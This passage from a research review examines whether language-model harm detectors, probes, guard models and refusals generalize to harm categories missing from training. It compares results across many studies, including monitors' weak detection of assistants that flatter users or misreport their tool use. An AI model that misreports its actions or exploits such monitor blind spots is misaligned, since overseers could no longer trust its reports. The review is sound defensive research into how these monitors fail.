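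They could also use the collapse metrics to choose scores for a new model. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 networks picked a shortlist of scores for ResNet-18 networks without seeing any unfamiliar images. The shortlist's average shortfall from the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than that of the strongest single fixed score. But on fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

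The study compared scores with each other but didn't measure transfer or test whether collapse improves detection overall, so its results neither confirm nor refute the trade-off. They do limit how far the energy-score results generalize. A safety-tuned language model resembles the fine-tuned transformers more than it resembles VGG-13, because it also starts from pretrained weights. Those transformers showed only weak collapse, and no type of score was clearly best for them on near shifts, which new harms are likely to be.

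### From image classes to a harm label

In the image experiments, an unfamiliar image belongs to none of the training classes, so the model should reject it. A new kind of harm, however, still belongs to the class "harmful". If stalking were new to the model, a perfect harm classifier would group a stalking prompt with prompts about weapons and fraud, while a perfect detector of unfamiliar categories would separate it from them. Progress on one goal can therefore look like failure on the other.

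Going from 100 classes to two also changes what the energy score can register. Suppose the classifier's output is x for "harmful" and −x for "harmless", where x is the horizontal coordinate in the earlier example. The score is then

S = log(eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

The energy score is about 4.0 at either class mean and 1.13 at (1, 3), so it can flag that prompt as unfamiliar. But it is also 4.0 for the stalking prompt at (−4, 6), which the distance-based detector flagged easily, because the vertical coordinate has no effect on either output. With two opposite outputs, the energy score only measures how far a prompt is from the boundary, and so how confident the classifier is. A classifier with 100 outputs can respond to differences in many more directions.

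The study of 22 scores included a coarser version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels, still ten times as many as the two labels "harmful" and "harmless". The size of the trade-off in image networks is therefore a poor guide to its size in a safety-tuned model. The principle of reading different layers for different tasks carries over more easily. For example, developers can use an earlier layer to learn a new category of harm and a later one to flag unfamiliar prompts.

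### Unfamiliar prompts in language models

Several teams have applied OOD detection to text by treating harmless prompts or conversations as the familiar set. Such a detector is appealing because it needs no examples of harm, so its training data cannot be missing a category of harm.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a detector of this kind from about 40,000 harmless prompts. Three text-embedding models convert each new prompt into vectors. The detector measures the prompt's position relative to its nearest neighbors and flags it if the measurements are unusual for a harmless prompt. The results aren't direct evidence about neural collapse, because the vectors come from general embedding models rather than a model trained to refuse.

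One version of the detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on all six collections of toxic text. On requests for harmful help, the results were mixed: 0.96 on AdvBench, but 0.81 on HarmBench and 0.61 on BeaverTails. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, it had to flag 59% of the harmless ones. (The paper calls this rate FPR95 as well, but it counts harmless prompts flagged, whereas the image studies count unfamiliar images accepted.)

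The high scores for toxic text may come partly from its form. The familiar prompts are instructions and questions for an assistant, while several of the toxic collections are tweets or online comments. A detector could separate the two by genre, so a fair test would include harmless tweets. The same problem affects the paper's finding that a detector trained on English works in more than a dozen languages. The harmful prompts were in those languages and the harmless ones were in English, so the language alone could make a prompt look unusual.

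The prompts in HarmBench and BeaverTails are closer to a new kind of harm, since many of them read like ordinary requests. Ganguly and colleagues also tried nine standard OOD scores from image research on the same prompts. On BeaverTails, seven of the nine had an AUROC of 0.36 or less, far below chance, so by those seven measures harmful prompts were generally more familiar than harmless ones.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) instead used the internal activations of six chat models. They converted the activations into sparse autoencoder features and grouped about 206,000 safe examples into clusters. They scored each new example by its distance from the nearest cluster center, counting only the features most often active in safe data. In the five larger models, this score separated safe from unsafe examples with an AUROC between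 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe trained on labeled unsafe examples.

The researchers read the activations at the last token of the model's reply, not at the end of the prompt, and by then the model may already have refused. Refusals are presumably rarer in the safe data, so the detector may partly be flagging the refusal. If so, it would be least useful when the model fails to refuse a new kind of harmful prompt.

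The researchers then tested the detector on two kinds of harmless text that were missing from its training data, everyday scenarios from a commonsense test and requests for help from a dataset of assistant conversations. When they counted these among the safe examples, AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, and it was below 0.5 in three of the six models. It fell because the detector had been measuring unfamiliarity, and much of the unfamiliar text was now harmless.

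A small amount of labeled data fixed this. Unsafe examples and new harmless ones tended to fall near different clusters, so the researchers adjusted the score separately for each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. An unusual example's position can therefore indicate whether it is harmful. But the adjustment used examples of the same kinds of unsafe text that appeared in the test, so the task became harm classification with few labels instead of OOD detection. The high scores don't show that the adjusted detector would detect a kind of harm missing from the labeled examples.

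Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined the two tasks in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models on a deliberately narrow set of safe and unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set. Most involve an assistant's conduct, such as flattery or lying about the use of software tools, but one is jailbreaks.

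Their combined monitor adds two scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

S_guard is high when the guard model rates a conversation as unsafe, and S_OOD is high when the conversation is unlike the safe training data. The researchers chose the largest weight λ that didn't reduce the monitor's ability to catch familiar unsafe conversations. The two main OOD scores they tested were perplexity and Mahalanobis distance. Perplexity is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the guard model's last-layer activations are from those of safe conversations, allowing for how much the safe activations vary in each direction.

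| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | New failures caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless Swahili chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 97.8% |

*All monitors flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The first column is an average over the seven kinds of failure.*

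Out-of-distribution detection helped most with jailbreaks, which often look strange. It helped little when an assistant hid or misreported its use of tools, and every method caught less than 20% of those cases. Perplexity provided more than half of the total gain and caused far fewer false alarms on the Swahili chats, which were machine translations of harmless conversations.

In the largest of these guard models, based on Qwen2.5-32B, Feng and colleagues found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe and unsafe ones toward opposite ends. Some new failures, including flattery, also fell along this line, and Mahalanobis distance improved their detection less than it did for failures far from the line. This bears on the empty-space argument, because concentrating the familiar data along a line didn't push everything new away from it. The researchers suggest that a model's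 representations can lose distinctions that don't matter in training. Critics of tight clusters expect this kind of damage, but the comparison doesn't show whether these distinctions were clearer before the guard model was trained.

The researchers easily reduced the Swahili false alarms by adding 20 harmless Swahili chats to the data that defines "familiar" for the Mahalanobis score. The share flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught 44.8% of new failures. This fix requires people to review flagged conversations and confirm which are harmless. Their review could also uncover new harms, which developers could label and add to the guard model's training data.

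## How detectors perform on harms and datasets left out of training

Researchers can test a detector on unfamiliar harm by leaving either a whole dataset or a single category, such as fraud, out of its training. A left-out dataset differs from the training data in subject and writing style, and often in how it defines harm. Performance usually drops more on a left-out dataset than on a left-out category.

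### One harmful training set

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe learned to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones, using the last layer's representation at the end of the prompt. On new prompts from the same two sets, the probes were more than 98% accurate.

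The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca's harmless instructions and harmful questions from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other benchmarks. The probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. Detection did not consistently improve with larger models.

The form of the prompts may explain much of this failure. Both harmful training sets consist mainly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe could fit its training data by treating questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, but it would then miss nearly everything in the new benchmarks.

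Another experiment supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts labelled 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful. After GPT-4o changed the sentence structure of the rewrites, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

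But little in the probes' training data required them to learn anything better, since it paired each set of harmful prompts with harmless ones from a different source. Some of the rewrites were also odd. The researchers told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. The representations may contain much more than the probes learned from this data. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly identified at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts in both benchmarks.

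On familiar data, classifiers that counted only words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes. They scored between 84% and 100%, and most scored above 95%. A probe's high accuracy on such data is therefore no evidence that it recognizes harm.

Probes do better than word counts when the harmful and harmless prompts use similar words, as in XSTest. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on XSTest for probes from four model families, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote, the same probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier scored 0.64. The probes therefore detect something beyond wording, but for one family their advantage on OR-Bench was only 0.03.

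### Many training sets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a leave-one-dataset-out test of probes on four models, using 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden instructions. The probes had AUROCs above 0.99 under ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. On left-out datasets, the AUROCs fell to between 0.83 and 0.92, a loss of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

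This loss seems mild compared with the near-total failures that Wang and colleagues found, partly because Fomin's probes were trained on much broader data. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with last-layer probes, so their results for that model can be compared.

| Harmful training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions only (Wang and colleagues) | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
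| BeaverTails only (Wang and colleagues) | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| All datasets but the one tested (Fomin) | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |

*All probes use their default cutoffs.*

With broad training data, the probe caught most of AdvBench and flagged fewer harmless prompts. The studies aren't exactly comparable, because they used different kinds of probe and probably different selections from HarmBench. But the difference on AdvBench is large, probably in part because Fomin's training data for that test still included HarmBench, which contains similar requests.

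Even Fomin's probe missed more than half of the HarmBench prompts, which breadth doesn't explain. The share of harmful prompts a probe misses depends on both how it ranks prompts and the cutoff, whereas AUROC depends only on the ranking. If a probe gives every harmless prompt a score of 0.1 and every harmful prompt from a new dataset a score of 0.4, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it catches none of the harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed cutoff, so their probes may have ranked the new harmful prompts better than their results suggest.

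Fomin's AUROC also pools the predictions for all the left-out datasets, which can hide a failure on one of them. The probe for Llama caught 98.9% of a left-out set of attacks through software tools, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. Reading the representation at the end of the chat template instead of the end of the user's message raised the detection rate on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on a set of email attacks from 71% to 29%.

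Developers can't solve the cutoff problem by choosing one value in advance, because a cutoff can be too strict for one new dataset and too lenient for another. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a direction computed from a few labelled examples in each of several datasets. On left-out datasets, the direction still separated acceptable from unacceptable text somewhat better than chance. But when the researchers used one cutoff across datasets, the false-positive rate at 95% detection rose to between 77% and 94%. The XSTest probes had a similar problem, flagging about a third of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding requests at their default cutoff.

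### Dataset shortcuts

Six of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A probe can label these prompts correctly by recognizing their dataset, without detecting any harm. The datasets are easy to recognize, since a classifier using the same activations identified a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy.

Probes can also learn such shortcuts from datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts. On one with equal numbers of each, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when Fomin left it out of training. Prompts from one source can share wording or formatting that helps a probe classify them but causes errors on prompts from other sources.

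Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples and removing directions that identify datasets. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions most useful for recognizing datasets raised accuracy by 21 points on the left-out email attacks but lowered it by 34 points on the attacks through software tools. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Information about a prompt's source and its harm therefore seems to overlap in the model's representations.

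Fomin does not attribute the whole gap to individual shortcuts. A sparse autoencoder analysis of Llama identified 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated.

### Leaving out a category within one dataset

These shortcuts still work when a new category comes from a familiar dataset. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) trained probes on Llama with each of BeaverTails' 14 harm categories left out in turn, then rotated them into the representation space of another model, Falcon-Mamba. The rotated probes had an AUROC of 1.00 on the left-out categories. On XSTest, the results were also nearly perfect for seven of the eight left-out categories.

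This result differs from the earlier failures of probes trained on BeaverTails, perhaps because the two tests changed different things. Leaving out a BeaverTails category changes the subject but keeps the style of the questions, while moving to AdvBench changes both the style and many of the subjects. A perfect score within BeaverTails may therefore mean only that all its harmful prompts differ from its harmless ones in some consistent way, and it can't show that a probe would recognize stalking in ordinary conversation.

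Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran a similar test on LEG, a small guard model that also marks the words that justify its label. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, a dataset whose unsafe prompts are labeled by topic, and another on the same data without any examples about four randomly chosen topics. The F1 score combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

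| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

LEG's performance hardly fell on three of the four topics, which Islam and Surdeanu take as evidence that it learned general signals of unsafe behavior. The disinformation test was easy, however, because WildGuardMix has a separate category for causing material harm by spreading misinformation, which wasn't among the four removed. LEG could therefore still learn from very similar prompts.

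On copyright, the share of harmful prompts that LEG caught fell by more than its F1 score did. If a topic's test set contains only harmful prompts, every flag is correct and F1 = 2r/(1 + r), where r is the share of prompts caught. An F1 of 87.3 then means that LEG caught about 77% of the copyright prompts, and an F1 of 62.2 means about 45%. A test set with no harmless prompts also can't show whether the model scored high on the other topics by flagging too many prompts.

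Copyright requests may be hard to detect because they seldom sound dangerous. A request for the full text of a novel contains no word like "bomb" or "kill". Even with copyright in its training data, LEG scored only 47.7 at marking the words that made these prompts unsafe, its lowest score for any topic. Copyright is therefore more like the stalking example than violence is, because requests of both kinds can be harmful without using alarming words.

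### Safety fine-tuning on one kind of harm

LEG is a separate classifier, so its results don't show whether a chat model would refuse an unfamiliar harm. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested refusals directly in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open pretrained model, for helpfulness alone. The resulting model gave harmful replies to 92% of their HarmBench test prompts.

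They then fine-tuned copies of this model on 500 ordinary requests and 500 harmful ones. For "broad" models, the harmful requests covered many categories. For "narrow" models, all 500 came from a single category, either harassment or illegal activity.

The training replies followed one of four constitutions, or written sets of principles. Three drew on virtue ethics, consequentialism and deontology respectively, and the fourth required the model to defer to human authority. Another language model used the chosen constitution to criticize and rewrite harmful replies, so the reasons given for declining the same request differed between constitutions.

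Before training, the researchers checked the narrow data for examples of the categories they planned to hold out. They used Claude and Gemini to screen 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and removed the two that were flagged. The same check of 700 illegal-activity prompts for misinformation flagged none. They then tested the models trained on harassment with requests about chemical and biological harm, and the models trained on illegal activity with requests for misinformation. They sampled five replies to each prompt and used Claude to judge whether the replies were harmful.

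| Constitution | Chemical/biological: broad | Chemical/biological: harassment only | Chemical/biological: illegal only | Misinformation: broad | Misinformation: harassment only | Misinformation: illegal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8.6 | **44.3** | 8.1 | 4.1 | 9.3 | **13.3** |
| Deference | 10.5 | **44.3** | 14.3 | 24.1 | 51.9 | **28.9** |
| Consequentialism | 13.8 | **31.9** | 8.6 | 5.2 | 18.9 | **24.4** |
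| Deontology | 7.6 | **36.7** | 4.8 | 3.0 | 26.7 | **15.2** |

*Percentage of replies judged harmful. Bold marks the categories that the researchers screened out of the narrow training data. The helpful-only model scored 97.6% on chemical and biological harm and 90.7% on misinformation.*

Training on harassment alone thus prevented more than half of the harmful replies about chemical and biological harm, without a detector or labeled examples of the new category. This is some of the strongest evidence that learning to refuse one harm can make a model refuse others. But 32% to 44% of the replies were still harmful, roughly two to five times the rate for the matching broad models.

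Orgad and colleagues found weights shared between harm categories, and these might help explain the transfer. But they found them mainly in models with broad safety training, so narrow fine-tuning may not act on these weights.

The harm rates don't measure how often the narrow models refused harmless requests, so some of the transfer could be general caution. The 500 ordinary requests in the training data should have made this less likely, but they may not have included harmless requests that sound harmful. Del Pinal and colleagues also excluded copyright, the topic on which LEG lost most, from the main test of whether refusals transfer, because even their broad models did badly on it. They suspect that the training data had few good copyright examples.

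### New categories and rules for guard models

Other studies test guard models on categories that developers define after or separately from the training data. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that answers a specific question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. The evaluation uses 52 narrow categories whose names and boundaries differ from those in training. Some of the texts are harmful but should still get a "no", such as a text about kidnapping when the question concerns physical violence. A detector that recognized only harm in general would wrongly answer "yes" to these.

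After training on public safety datasets, the guard had an F1 of 61.1% and caught only 46% of the texts in the target category. The researchers then added training examples that language models had written to illustrate fine distinctions between harms. F1 rose to 84.4% and the share of texts caught rose to 95%, but the share of the guard's flags that were correct fell from 91% to 76%.

Some of this gain may come from style, because the same language models generated the added training data and the validation set. But the final model, which combines several trained versions, also scored 91.3% on a test set generated by different language models, so style can't easily explain the whole gain. The categories weren't entirely new, since ten of the 12 broad groups in the evaluation have a loose counterpart in training.

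A guard may also need to report that a harm falls outside its list of categories. *ProGuard* (2025) tested this by removing half the categories from the list and asking guards whether unsafe examples belonged to any that remained. This task is closer to OOD detection than to harm classification, and most guards struggled with it.

Guard models can also fail badly on local rules. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), average scores on one university's rules ranged from 0 for two models to 0.82 out of 1 for the best. Such rules can forbid things that a general safety dataset treats as harmless, so a low score may reflect a different definition of harm rather than a failure to recognize it.

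Detectors for harmful combinations of images and text also perform much worse on datasets other than their own. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports that one detector's F1, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, fell from 80.8% on its own dataset to 47.3% and 49.8% on two others.

Once someone has identified the new material, a few examples can recover some of the lost performance. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, put labeled examples in a language model's prompt instead of retraining it. F1 fell from 88.7% on standard benchmarks to 79.5% on posts from the social network Mastodon. Using Mastodon posts as the examples, with a reason for each label, raised it to 87.5%. They also found that a single example or definition could be enough to add a category.

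### Distance from the training data

Detectors seem likely to lose the most performance on harms least like those in training, as image networks did when they moved from pets to cars. The clearest support comes from the models trained on illegal activity, which had harm rates of 5% to 14% on chemical and biological requests. Those rates were about as low as the broad models' and far below the 32% to 44% of the models trained on harassment.

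Both sets of models answered the same test prompts, so prompt difficulty can't explain the difference, but overlap in the training data might. Del Pinal and colleagues screened the illegal-activity prompts for misinformation, but not for chemical or biological content. One of the held-out chemical and biological prompts is a question about where to buy party drugs, which would fit easily under illegal activity.

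There is no such clear order for misinformation. Models trained on harassment gave less misinformation than those trained on illegal activity under virtue ethics and consequentialism, but more under deference and deontology. The replies used in training also matter, so even if there is a single distance between harassment and misinformation, it doesn't determine the result on its own.

Sadhu and colleagues found that performance dropped more sharply when the test data were less closely related to the training data. Their 11 datasets covered ordinary safety, regulatory questions and compliance with written rules. The average AUROC was 0.728 when they left one dataset out of training, compared with 0.849 when they included examples from the tested dataset. It fell to about chance when they left out every safety dataset or every compliance dataset, at 0.55 and 0.48 respectively. A bag-of-words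 classifier, which ignores word order, also averaged 0.728 on single left-out datasets, so shared vocabulary may account for some of the apparent transfer between related datasets.

Shared vocabulary is one way to measure how far a test prompt is from the training data. Islam and Surdeanu compared each test prompt with its closest match in a training set, dividing the number of distinct words the two share by the total number of distinct words across them. They also trained LEG on each of three datasets and tested it on the others. The table combines these results for the largest version of the model. The loss is relative to a model trained on the test dataset's own training examples.

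| Trained on | Tested on | Test prompts with overlap below 0.1 | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 11.5% | 16.9 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 12.3% | 8.6 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 16.9% | 9.5 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 43.3% | 8.7 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 55.4% | 20.2 |

*The loss is in percentage points.*

The loss is smallest for the pair with the fewest prompts that lack a close match, and largest for the pair with the most such prompts. But the four pairs in between follow no clear pattern. Differences in how the datasets define and label harm could matter as much as vocabulary.

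Distance is therefore a plausible but weak predictor. No one in these studies chose a measure of distance between harm categories in advance and tested whether it predicted the loss. Del Pinal and colleagues chose pairs of categories they judged far apart, and the LEG topics were selected at random. A useful measure would also have to reflect more than subject matter, since violence transferred well and copyright didn't.

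### Whether compression explains the results

These studies show how well detectors and refusals generalize, but none measures how much safety training compresses a model's representations of harmful prompts and then tests the same model on a harm left out of training. They therefore don't show that collapse caused the successes or the failures.

Some results make collapse an unlikely explanation for the failures of narrowly trained probes. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and BeaverTails, using both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models, and tested them on AdvBench. Probes on the pretrained versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen caught 33.1%, 46.7% and 45.7% of the AdvBench prompts, while those on the tuned versions caught 34.2%, 41.7% and 43.4%.

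If safety training had caused these failures by merging the harms, the pretrained models should have done much better. Only two of the three did better, by at most five points. The comparison isn't decisive, because instruction tuning teaches models much more than refusals, and the probes' narrow training data may have hidden any effect of the representations.

The probes also failed at every depth the researchers tested. Those on the first layer caught between 23% and 33% of AdvBench, and those on the last layer caught between 34% and 43%. In Gemma and Qwen, probes on the middle layer did a few percentage points better than those on the last, which is consistent with some useful features being lost near the output. In Llama, however, probes on the last layer did best by ten points.

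Other studies measure the geometry of harm representations without testing detectors on harms left out of training. One is the study of harm directions in OLMo. Another, *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026), examined the part of each category's harm direction that remains after subtracting its overlap with general harm. Adding this remainder to a model's activations could cause refusals, though the effect varied among the three models tested. It could also strengthen the general harm signal in later layers, even though the two were at right angles where the researchers added it. A new harm might therefore trigger refusal through features specific to it, even if it doesn't start out in a common harmful cluster.

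Feng and colleagues came closest to combining the two measurements, but they examined their guard model's geometry only after training. The broad and narrow models of Del Pinal and colleagues would suit such a comparison because they share a starting point and differ in known ways. But the refusals used to train those models give varied reasons, so a test of neural collapse would also need models trained on the same prompts with one repeated refusal.
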